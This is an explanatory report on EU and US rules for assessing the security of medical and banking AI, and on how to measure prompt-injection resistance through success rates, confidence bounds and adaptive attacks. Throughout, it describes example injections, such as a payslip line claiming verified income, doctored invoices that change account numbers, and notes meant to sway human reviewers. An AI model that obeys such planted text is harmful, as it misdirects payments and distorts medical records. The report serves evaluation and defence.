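The assistant in the running example also drafts orders that the referral letter calls for. If it copies an order the family doctor wrote, the manufacturer can argue that the doctor made the recommendation. But if it works out from the symptoms which scan the patient needs, the recommendation comes from the software. A language model may do either, depending on how the letter is worded, so the manufacturer's argument holds only if the assistant is restricted to copying.

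A hospital that builds such an assistant for its own use may not need a notified body either. If a health institution makes and uses a device itself, the Medical Device Regulation exempts the device from most of its rules, except those in Annex I. One condition is that no equivalent device on the market adequately meets the patients' needs.

### Electronic health record systems

The assistant writes its notes into an electronic health record system, which is covered by the European Health Data Space Regulation (2025). The regulation applies to software that healthcare providers use to store, edit, view or exchange important categories of health data, such as patient summaries and prescriptions. These systems must include one component that exchanges data in a common European format and another that logs access to the data. The manufacturer tests both components in a digital testing environment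 and does its own assessment of the system, without a notified body. The rules apply from March 2029 to systems that handle patient summaries and prescriptions, and from March 2031 to those that handle medical images, laboratory results and discharge reports.

A record system that is not a medical device can also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Health Data Space Regulation amended that Act so that manufacturers of these systems show they meet its security requirements through the Regulation's own procedure. A hospital's central patient database may therefore have no outside assessor under either law, although an app that recommends insulin doses needs one.

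An AI system that is high-risk or a medical device must meet the requirements for the two components if its manufacturer claims that it works with them. These requirements deal with data exchange and logging. An access log could help investigators see who opened a patient's record, but it would not show that a sentence in a referral letter had altered the summary.

### The proposed revision of the device regulations

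The Commission published its proposal to revise both device regulations on 16 December 2025. Its evaluation had found that the regulations made devices safer, but often at disproportionate cost to manufacturers.

Lawyers disagree about how much the proposal would change for software. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) lists software among the products that would move to lower classes, and says that devices in the lower class would no longer need a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and predicts that almost all medical device software will stay in class IIa or higher. If an assistant that summarises letters moved to class I, it would no longer need a notified body, and it would also lose its high-risk status as a device under the AI Act, because that status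 depends on the need for third-party assessment.

Notified bodies' certificates are currently valid for at most five years. The UK Government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* explains that future certificates would generally not expire, though a notified body could set an expiry date on justified grounds. Periodic reviews would continue. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, notified bodies would carry out surveillance audits only once every two years and could routinely do them remotely.

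The proposal would strengthen the security rules in other respects. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the proposal would explicitly add cybersecurity to the general safety and performance requirements. Device manufacturers would also have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, as the Cyber Resilience Act already requires of manufacturers of the products it covers.

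The AI Act currently lists the device regulations in Section A of its Annex I, so its high-risk requirements apply directly to medical devices. The proposal would move those regulations to Section B. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in that section, and the product laws must incorporate the high-risk requirements. A notified body's duty to check a device's AI security would then depend on which of those requirements the device regulations had incorporated.

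Medical Device Network reports that the European Parliament backed the same move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, during the Digital Omnibus negotiations. One expert it interviewed welcomed the idea but expected a "disorderly transition". In May, Parliament and the Council agreed to exempt only machinery in this way. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* described a more limited mechanism for medical devices, which became the Commission's power to limit overlapping requirements.

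The proposal is still going through the legislative process. On 1 July 2026, the member of Parliament responsible for it published a draft report with more than 130 amendments. According to Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision*, one amendment would let the Commission decide for the whole EU whether a CE-marked product is a medical device and which class it belongs to. This could prevent national authorities from reaching different conclusions about the same software.

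Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to remove AI requirements that duplicate those in device law and asks the Commission to write specific rules for AI-based devices through delegated acts. It also wants to allow some product updates without a full new assessment. Parliament scheduled the plenary vote for its 14 to 17 December session, after which it can begin negotiations with the Council. Until the two institutions agree, the existing classes and five-year certificates remain in force.

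### Review by the FDA in the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the cybersecurity of medical devices itself. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the agency regulates only some health care applications of AI as devices.

One of the exclusions could cover the hospital assistant. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) explains that Congress removed some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns. It must also display or analyse medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. An assistant that recommends treatment and shows the referral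 letter beside its recommendation might qualify. If it did, the FDA would not review its security before sale, although in the EU it would still need a notified body. A hidden instruction makes the last criterion harder to meet, because the clinician cannot review text that the screen does not show.

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets cybersecurity requirements for "cyber devices", medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. A manufacturer seeking authorisation to sell one must submit a list of its software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. The manufacturer must also have processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure.

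The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends how to meet these requirements. It is not binding, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. The agency issued it on 3 February 2026 to replace the June 2025 edition. According to RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance*, some of the revisions bring it into line with the FDA's new quality management rules.

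The guidance is much more detailed on testing than its European counterpart. Manufacturers should show that they have implemented each security requirement and that their protective measures work against the threats they have identified. They should test abuse cases, malformed and unexpected inputs, and combinations of vulnerabilities, and analyse the software's code. Penetration test reports should give the test's scope, duration, methods and results, as well as the testers' expertise and their independence from the developers.

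The FDA does not always require external testers, but says third parties may sometimes be necessary to ensure enough independence. A manufacturer that uses one should submit the original report and explain any finding it has decided not to fix or to fix later. FDA reviewers can therefore see weaknesses that a summary by the manufacturer might omit. The manufacturer is still responsible for the recommended tests, so FDA review does not mean that the agency itself has attacked the device.

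The sections on security testing and system architecture diagrams do not mention language models or prompt injection. A manufacturer could test a planted instruction as an abuse case or an unexpected input, and a reviewer could ask for such a test. However, ordinary fuzz testing might miss the problem, because an injected sentence can be well-formed.

FDA reviewers ask about threats specific to AI. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports a dramatic increase in such questions, for example about attackers corrupting training data. The firm links the increase to the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices and to a technical report on machine-learning security that the agency has recognised. Blue Goat Cyber, a device security company, includes prompt injection among the threats it says manufacturers should now address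 in their applications. In October 2026, the company noted that the FDA guidance was still a draft and that its proposals were not current requirements.

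## Who assesses AI in banking and insurance

EU financial law mostly regulates the institution that uses the software, so a bank or insurer can usually buy AI that no outside body has examined. It must test its own systems, and supervisors check how the institution and its most important technology suppliers manage risk. The AI Act adds requirements for a few financial uses, but the provider assesses those systems itself.

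### Credit scoring and insurance pricing under the AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists two financial uses as high-risk: evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Systems for detecting financial fraud are an exception. If a language model reads the applicant's documents, a loan applicant could attempt prompt injection, for example by hiding a line in a payslip saying that the lender has already verified a higher income. The provider decides how to test for this and assesses the system under internal control.

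The provider may be the lender itself, because the definition in Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* includes anyone who builds or commissions an AI system and puts it into service under their own name. If the system runs on another company's language model, that company is responsible for the model and the lender is responsible for the system built on it, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

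A lender or insurer must also assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act. The institution does this assessment itself and examines effects on people, such as discrimination, rather than the system's resistance to attack.

A notified body could still be involved if a bank used biometrics, for example to pick out known fraudsters on branch cameras. Under Article 43, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider of such a system may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards; otherwise it must use a notified body. These rules don't cover a face login that only confirms a customer's identity.

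The product-safety rule that brings notified bodies into the assessment of medical AI is less likely to matter in finance. Under Article 6, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, the rule applies only to products covered by the laws in Annex I, which do not cover banking software. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council also narrowed "safety component" to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, which excludes systems that only automate work or assist users.

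Both procedures can apply to one insurance scheme. If a health insurer sets premiums using readings from a wearable heart monitor that is a class IIa medical device, a notified body would assess the monitor, and the provider of the pricing system would assess its own system.

The bank agent from the earlier sections is not high-risk merely because it handles money. Nannini and colleagues include a very similar product in their survey of agents, one that extracts data from invoices, checks them against purchase orders and triggers payments. They conclude that it becomes high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness, and that customer service agents are high-risk if they contribute to credit or insurance decisions.

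### Regular testing under DORA

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial institutions. All but the smallest must have a programme for testing their information and communication technology. At least once a year, they must run appropriate tests on every system that supports a critical or important function, meaning one whose disruption would seriously damage the institution's finances, services or legal compliance. The testers must be independent, but an institution may use its own employees if it avoids conflicts of interest.

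A bank whose payment service depended on the agent would therefore have to test it every year. DORA leaves the type of test open, and its examples range from questionnaires and vulnerability scans to source code reviews and penetration tests. A bank could scan the agent's servers for outdated software every year without ever testing the agent with an invoice that contains a planted instruction. A supervisor could object that this ignores an obvious risk, because DORA requires institutions to consider their specific ICT risks when they plan tests.

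DORA requires only two kinds of firm to do a vulnerability assessment before putting software into use: central securities depositories, which keep records of who owns securities, and central counterparties, which guarantee trades between buyers and sellers. These firms do not have to use an outside assessor.

### Threat-led penetration testing

Larger institutions must also undergo threat-led penetration testing. Testers imitate real attacks on the institution's live systems, and the staff who defend those systems don't know about the test. DORA requires a test at least every three years, though the authority can ask for more or less frequent tests.

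The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) specifies which institutions must take part by default.

| Institution | Condition |
|---|---|
| Bank | It is systemically important, globally or nationally, or belongs to such a group |
| Payment institution | It handled more than €150 billion in payments in each of the previous two years |
| Electronic money institution | It passed the same payments threshold, or had more than €40 billion in electronic money outstanding, in each of those years |
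| Central securities depository or central counterparty | None |
| Electronic trading venue | It had the largest national market share in certain instruments, or more than 5% of the EU market, in each of the previous two years |
| Insurer | It exceeds several size thresholds, including €1.5 billion in annual premiums |

An authority can exempt an institution from the requirement if its risks and importance do not justify a test. It can also add institutions that fall outside these categories.

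The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, may use only external testers. Other institutions may use their own staff with the authority's approval, but must hire external testers for every third test. The specialists who research likely attackers must always come from outside. An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years each. The institution chooses and pays the testers, but the authority can reject any it considers unqualified. The authority does not designate testing firms in advance in the way that member states designate notified bodies.

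The institution has six months from the authority's notification to submit a document defining the scope. Outside specialists then typically spend about four weeks studying which attackers are likely to target the institution and how. They propose attack scenarios, and the institution selects at least three. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. If the testers get stuck, the few employees who know about the test can give them information or access so they can try the next step.

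The testers report within four weeks of the attack's end. Within ten weeks, the defenders submit their own report and replay the attack with the testers. The institution then sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing each weakness, including an analysis of its cause. The authority then issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. An institution can receive one even if the testers reached all their targets.

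### Whether the test must include an AI agent

DORA's testing articles do not mention AI agents, so agents fall under the same rules as other software. The institution must identify all the systems that support its critical functions, including those it has outsourced. It then proposes which functions to test, and the authority validates the scope. The test must cover several or all critical functions, so a bank could in principle leave payments out. A large bank would find that omission hard to justify, because the selection criteria include a function's importance to daily business and to the financial sector.

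Even if payments are in scope, the testers may never attack the agent. If their target is to send money from a customer's account, they might succeed by stealing an employee's password and have no reason to try anything else. The scenarios are mostly based on known attackers, which favours established methods. One scenario may instead be based on a possible future threat, so a bank could use it for prompt injection, but is not required to. The European Commission requires external testers to have skills that include exploit development, social engineering and physical break-ins, but it does not require experience with language models.

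If the testers did send the agent a doctored invoice, they could see whether the agent changed the account number, whether the employee released the payment, and whether the bank's security staff noticed. A test of the language model alone would miss these things. The Commission similarly distinguishes conventional penetration tests, which often examine one system in isolation, from threat-led tests, which also cover people and procedures.

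A successful attack would prove that the bank's actual setup has the weakness, and the bank would have to plan a remedy. A failed attack would be much weaker evidence, because the testers might have sent only a few invoices to avoid alerting the defenders or disrupting real payments. That would be too few attempts to reliably estimate the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

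A bank considering the same agent would probably not see the result either. The testers need authorisation to disclose their findings, and the attestation mainly saves institutions from repeating the test in another member state.

Pooled testing could produce evidence about a supplier's product for several banks at once. If taking part in one bank's test could harm the supplier's customers outside the financial sector, the supplier may agree to hire an external tester, under the direction of one designated bank. At least one scenario must then include the supplier's systems. If several banks used the same hosted agent for payments, a pooled test would be DORA's closest equivalent to an outside test of the product, although it would take place after the banks had started using the agent.

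### Oversight of critical technology suppliers

DORA also allows the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets to designate technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the designations on 18 November 2025. The authorities started from the registers in which financial institutions record their technology contracts. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025), each supplier could respond before the final decision.

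The authorities designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. As of 2 December 2026, the list included no company that mainly develops AI, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Suppliers can also apply for designation voluntarily, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

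A lead overseer and an examination team supervise each designated supplier. PayTechLaw put the total staff at about 30 supervisors when the work began in 2026. According to Morgan Lewis, these supervisors can assess a supplier's risk management and governance, including its procedures for incident reporting, subcontracting and security. If an AI developer were designated, they could ask how it tests its models against prompt injection. Their findings would not establish whether a particular bank's agent was safe, because the bank or its software supplier adds its own instructions, tools and permissions to the model.

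Some banks use language models through a designated cloud company. The cloud company is then under oversight, but the separate company that trained the model is not. Under DORA, the bank remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations, whichever suppliers it uses.

### Three versions of the bank agent

If the bank buys the agent as a program that runs on the bank's own computers and relies on a remote language model, the agent is an ordinary product under the Cyber Resilience Act. The manufacturer can therefore assess it without an outside assessor once the Act's main duties apply. The remote processing probably also makes the manufacturer an ICT supplier under DORA. The bank must then do due diligence before signing the contract and, if the agent supports a critical function, tell its supervisor about the planned contract.

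If the bank instead uses the agent through a browser, the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply, and nobody has to do a conformity assessment. DORA's supplier rules apply, so the bank must judge whether the service is secure enough, using whatever information and test access it can negotiate. A small bank may have little bargaining power with a large software company.

A bank that builds the agent for its own staff also appears to be outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The bank can examine the whole design, except perhaps the language model if another company supplies it. However, the same bank builds, tests and uses the agent. DORA allows internal testers as long as they are independent.

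| Version | Assessor before use | Assessor if the agent also scores individuals' credit |
|---|---|---|
| Bought as software | Manufacturer, plus the bank's due diligence | Manufacturer |
| Hosted service | Bank, through due diligence on the supplier | Supplier |
| Built in-house | Bank | Bank |

The last column would apply if, for example, the agent decided whether to lend a self-employed plumber money to pay an invoice. The assessment would then follow the AI Act, but the company that provides the system would still carry it out.

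Once any of these versions supports a critical function, the bank must test it every year. If the bank is large enough for threat-led testing, outside testers may also attack the agent. No version needs an outside assessment before the bank starts using it.

### Guidance for banks and examiners in the United States

US authorities rely on guidance and regular bank examinations. The Treasury issued a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in financial services in February 2026. In April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve replaced their guidance on the statistical and other models that banks use. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the new guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports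 that the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly.

The OCC addressed those systems on 4 November 2026 in a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" for what US law previously called artificial intelligence. The framework's main principle is that controls should depend on the possible consequences of failure rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

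The framework has four risk tiers. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 4, the lowest, covers tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. The bank agent is hard to place because it handles payments but cannot release them. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists partially autonomous systems in the highest tier, so an examiner might put the agent there.

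Unlike DORA's testing articles, the OCC framework explicitly covers prompt injection. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says the framework treats the attack as a particular concern when an agent can carry out transactions or read sensitive information. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says the range of an agent's permissions and tools may count as part of what an attacker can exploit. National Law Review lists possible safeguards, including minimal permissions, limits on how often an agent can act, and a way to stop it immediately. It also mentions red-team tests, in which specialists play the attacker.

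Under the framework, human reviewers need enough time, information and authority to reject an action, and a large volume of approvals may make their review ineffective. An employee who releases hundreds of the bank agent's payments a day might not meet this standard. Steptoe also reports that a single validation may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes when a supplier updates the model.

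The framework gives examiners good questions, but it creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank could therefore deploy a payment agent without testing it for prompt injection and not breach the framework, though an examiner could still criticise the bank under existing rules on operational risk or suppliers. Examiners look at the bank's use of the system, so their work does not give the supplier a certificate to show other customers. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued a separate AI examination framework in September for banks under state supervision.

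Banking associations want security guidance for AI agents to remain voluntary. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026) reports on a March 2026 letter from the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The associations proposed a "nutrition label" for AI systems, with a standard set of information for every buyer and more detail for riskier or more complex systems. They also asked for non-binding example designs for connecting agents securely to other organisations' systems.

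Their main argument is that firms can adapt voluntary guidance to their own risks and technology. This is reasonable, since a fixed list of tests could quickly become outdated. A common label would also help smaller banks, which may not know what to ask a supplier. But the label's value would depend on who checked the information. If suppliers filled it in and nobody verified it, banks would still be relying on the suppliers' own claims, though in a better-organised form.

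### Threat-led testing in the United Kingdom

The Bank of England introduced CBEST, its threat-led testing scheme, in 2014, before the EU developed the framework behind DORA's tests. Regulators ask important financial firms to take part. Each firm hires accredited specialists to research likely attackers and imitate them. The regulators oversee the work and follow up on the firm's plan to fix the weaknesses. Like a DORA test, a CBEST test examines the firm rather than certifying a product, so it produces evidence about prompt injection only if the testers choose to try that attack on an AI system.

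## What a test of prompt-injection resistance can establish

Anyone who tests the bank agent, whether its manufacturer, a notified body or the bank itself, first has to define "resistant to prompt injection". Resistance is a property of the whole system relative to a stated attacker. The agent might resist a fraudster who can only send invoices, yet fail against one who can also edit the supplier list used to check those invoices. The definition therefore has to state what the attacker can write to, what they know, how many tries they get and what counts as success.

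*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate is an estimate, and that it is unclear what it estimates until the tester has specified the attacker's goals, the conditions and the criterion for success. The paper's main examples are jailbreaks, but the argument applies equally to prompt injection.

### The attacker and the criterion for success

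Invoices are the most obvious route for injecting text into the bank agent, but it may also read e-mails, suppliers' websites and the output of other programs. *SecPO* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to resist injection, draws on scenarios in which the attacker's text arrives through the agent's environment, tools, add-on skills or a combination of these. A test that uses only invoices doesn't show whether the agent resists injection through other sources.

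An attack could count as successful when the model requests a payment to the attacker's account, when the finished draft contains that account, or when an employee releases the money. Each stage can stop some attacks, so the measured success rate depends on which stage the testers choose. They must also decide whether to count near misses. *Render Before Reading* (2026) compares a strict criterion, under which the agent must complete the attacker's goal with the right values, with a relaxed one that also counts attempts with wrong or missing values. A payment request with one wrong digit in the attacker's account number fails the strict criterion, even though the model followed the attacker's instructions.

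A program can score the bank agent by comparing two account numbers. Scoring the hospital assistant is harder because a person or another model must judge whether a summary has left out something important, and errors in that judgement change the measured attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems for which the actual rate is 50%. A judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly could still report 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it more often counts failed attacks as successes for the first system and successful attacks as failures for the second.

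The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on how much effort each one takes and who is monitoring them. A fraudster can send hundreds of invoices with little effort, but a bank that notices a run of odd ones may block the sender.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of access to a model. An attacker may know everything about the model, including its internal values, or may see only its output, with or without the probabilities it assigned. Knowing the defence also helps the attacker. One defence they tested runs the model a second time with a dummy request, to see whether it still takes the same actions. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this defence and 95% with it. Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows the design. This is realistic for a commercial product, because a fraudster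 can buy a copy of the agent and practise attacks on it.

### A model's result and a product's result

A language model's developer may publish an attack success rate for the model, and a supplier may quote it for a product built on that model, even though the product's own rate can be very different. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) records separately whether the model follows the injected text and whether the whole system does something unauthorised. Suppose the bank agent's model follows one malicious invoice in five, but a conventional program checks each account number against the supplier file and stops nine out of ten of the resulting requests. The attack success rate is then 20% for the model and 2% for the product.

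The product can also be less resistant to prompt injection than the model. Its manufacturer may have given the model standing instructions to update supplier details from the latest invoice, or access to tools that the model's developer never tested. A bank therefore needs a result for the product as configured. If the test includes the employee who releases payments, the assessor should report the attack success rate before and after that employee's check, because another bank's staff may be busier or less careful.

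### Measures of attack success

Testers use "attack success rate" for several different quantities:

- Success per attempt is the share of all attempts that reach the attacker's goal.
- Success per scenario is the share of scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal, given a stated number of tries. A scenario pairs a task for the user with a goal for the attacker, such as paying a genuine invoice and redirecting the payment.
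- Success within k tries is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a scenario succeeds.
- The average case is the mean over all scenarios, and the worst case is the scenario in which the attacker does best.

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a test suite of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks. It reports attack success per scenario, along with a stricter measure that uses the most effective attack for each scenario to approximate an attacker who chooses well. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adds a measure of success within N separate tries, because both the attack software and the model can behave differently each time.

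If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who sends the bank agent 100 invoices has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The formula needs the rate for a single scenario, and an average over different scenarios can mislead. For example, a tester might try ten scenarios on the bank agent 30 times each and find that nine never succeed and the tenth succeeds 12 times.

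| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 12 of 300, or 4% |
| Success per scenario, with 30 tries each | 1 of 10, or 10% |
| Success per attempt in the worst scenario | 12 of 30, or 40% |
| Success within five tries in the worst scenario | About 94% |

The last figure is the share of all possible groups of five attempts, out of the 30 made, that contain at least one success, calculated with a formula in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). Putting the 4% average into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ instead gives about 18%. That is too high for the average scenario, where the figure is about 9%, and far too low for the worst scenario, where it is 94%, which is the relevant figure if a fraudster can choose the scenario.

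*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows the same effect in a real test. CAISI tried five malicious tasks on an agent 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one in 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. The tasks also differed in how much harm they would cause, from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately for this reason.

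The number of tries an attacker gets can change which of two agents looks more resistant. Suppose attacks on one agent succeed 2% of the time in every scenario, while attacks on another succeed half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the rest. With one try per scenario, the first agent looks better, because attacks on it succeed 2% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the second. Within 100 tries per scenario, an attacker would on average defeat the first agent in about 87% of scenarios and the second in 10%. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed a similar reversal between two jailbreak methods, one of which was less successful with a single try but more successful by the fifteenth. They use a modest number of tries at each target to estimate how success rates vary between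 targets, then use that variation to predict how often attacks would succeed with many more tries.

### Loss of useful function

A tester also has to report how well the product still does its job, because an agent that refuses every invoice has an attack success rate of zero. *AgentDojo* measures the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking, and the share it completes correctly during an attack without doing anything harmful. For the bank agent, these would be the share of ordinary invoices for which it prepares the correct payment, and the share of doctored invoices for which it still prepares the genuine payment.

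An agent can have a low attack success rate because it doesn't act. In *Render Before Reading*, no attacks succeeded against an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions. The records showed that the agent often put off financial actions when details were missing, so the experimenters told it to act without asking for clarification. The zero was accurate for that configuration, but it partly reflected the agent's tendency to hold back payments of any kind.

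*PISmith* (2026) compared a range of defences on 13 test collections and found that those that kept the model useful were easy to break, while those that were harder to break made it much less useful. A bank may reasonably accept some loss of function, but it needs figures for both usefulness and security to decide. It should also ask how often the agent passes a decision to a human. An agent that queries every second invoice may score well on security, but its reviewers may get used to approving requests without checking them.

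### What a clean result says about the success rate

Suppose the tester makes n attempts and none succeeds. A high success rate would make this result unlikely, but the rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which the probability of no successes in n attempts is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

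Medicine has used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications.

For the bank agent, 300 injection attempts with no successes put the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such attempts. The last column of the table shows what an attacker could achieve if the true rate equaled the bound.

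| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound on success per attempt | Probability of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The 95% figure describes the test procedure. If the true rate were 1% or more, at most about one in twenty tests of 300 attempts would record no successful injections. The probability that the agent's rate is below 1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

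If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the bound rises to about 1.6%. For results that include successes, *SecPO* publishes exact 95% confidence intervals, which have both a lower and an upper limit. Such an interval splits the 5% error probability evenly between the two limits, so if none of n attempts succeeds, its upper limit is about 3.7/n. A buyer comparing two reports should check that both use the same type of bound.

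### When the attempts are not independent

The bound assumes that every attempt reached the model and that the tester would have recognised a success. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes errors in a test program. An earlier version had reported that 62.8% of attacks succeeded against one model, but the corrected figure was zero. The paper attributes most of the original figure to attacks that were never delivered and to faulty scoring. The corrected program confirmed that the model had reached the injected text in 41 of 43 attacks. These faults made the model look worse, but an undelivered attack can also be mistaken for a successful defence. If the tester recognises only four in five successes, the upper bound after 300 attempts with no recorded success is 1.25% rather than 1%.

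The attempts must also be independent. A tester could write one message saying that a supplier has changed banks and then reword it 300 times. If the agent ignores the first version, it will probably ignore most of the others for the same reason. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) makes the point about jailbreaks that a figure for N tries means something only if the tries are genuinely different.

The effect on the bound can be large. Suppose the 300 attempts come from ten families of 30, and all the attempts in a family succeed or fail together. The tester then has only ten independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of attack families that succeed is about 26%. Real families are rarely so uniform, so the right figure would usually lie between 1% and 26%. Readers cannot work it out from a report that gives only the number of attempts.

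*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which an automated attacker, itself driven by a language model, made 15,000 attempts to extract secrets from a system that used ordinary program code to check each answer before delivering it. None succeeded. The 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.02%, but the rule assumes independent attempts, and here a single attacker generated them all and developed new ones from earlier results. The result is good evidence that this attacker could not get past the filter, but the test cannot support a bound as precise as 0.02%.

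### From fixed tests to adaptive attackers

Even if the attempts are independent, the bound holds only for the kind of attack the tester sampled. A fixed test uses attack texts written without reference to the product. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text based on how the product's defence responds. According to Nasr and colleagues, most adaptive attacks repeat the same cycle of proposing texts, scoring how well they worked, selecting the best and updating the approach. Either software or a person can run this cycle.

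A random sample of wordings estimates the average success rate, but it can miss the rare wording that an attacker of this kind is searching for. If one wording in 10,000 reliably defeats the bank agent, a random sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including it, so the agent would almost certainly pass. An attacker who finds that wording can then use it on every bank that has bought the agent and succeed nearly every time, even though the average success rate over all wordings would be 0.01%.

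Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for the majority. In CAISI's test, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while one that specialists developed against that particular model succeeded 81% of the time. The specialists developed their attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so the increase was not just the result of fitting an attack to a few cases.

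*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low attack success rates on fixed tests had rates of up to 50% under adaptive attack. Part of this gap may come from case selection, because the fixed test covered 420 cases, while the adaptive test, which is expensive to run, covered a subset of 40 vulnerable cases.

A failed adaptive attack is also ambiguous, because the attack itself may not have worked properly. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method for resisting injection, tried an automated attack that learns from the target's responses. In most configurations, the attack got no signal that it was getting closer, so it could not improve. The paper therefore does not treat the attack's failure as evidence of resistance and limits its claims to fixed attacks. A tester can check for this problem by running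 the same attack on the product with its defences switched off. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended product is little evidence that the defences work. The same check is useful for fixed tests. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a standard set of attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so any defence added to that model would have appeared to work.

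*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes what a stronger test would involve for agents whose actions pass through a separate control program. The attacker knows the rules the program enforces and, besides optimising the injected text, may forge the labels that record where data came from or try to persuade the human reviewer to approve an action. To persuade the reviewer of the bank agent's actions, the attacker might send an invoice with a note that plausibly explains why the account number has changed.

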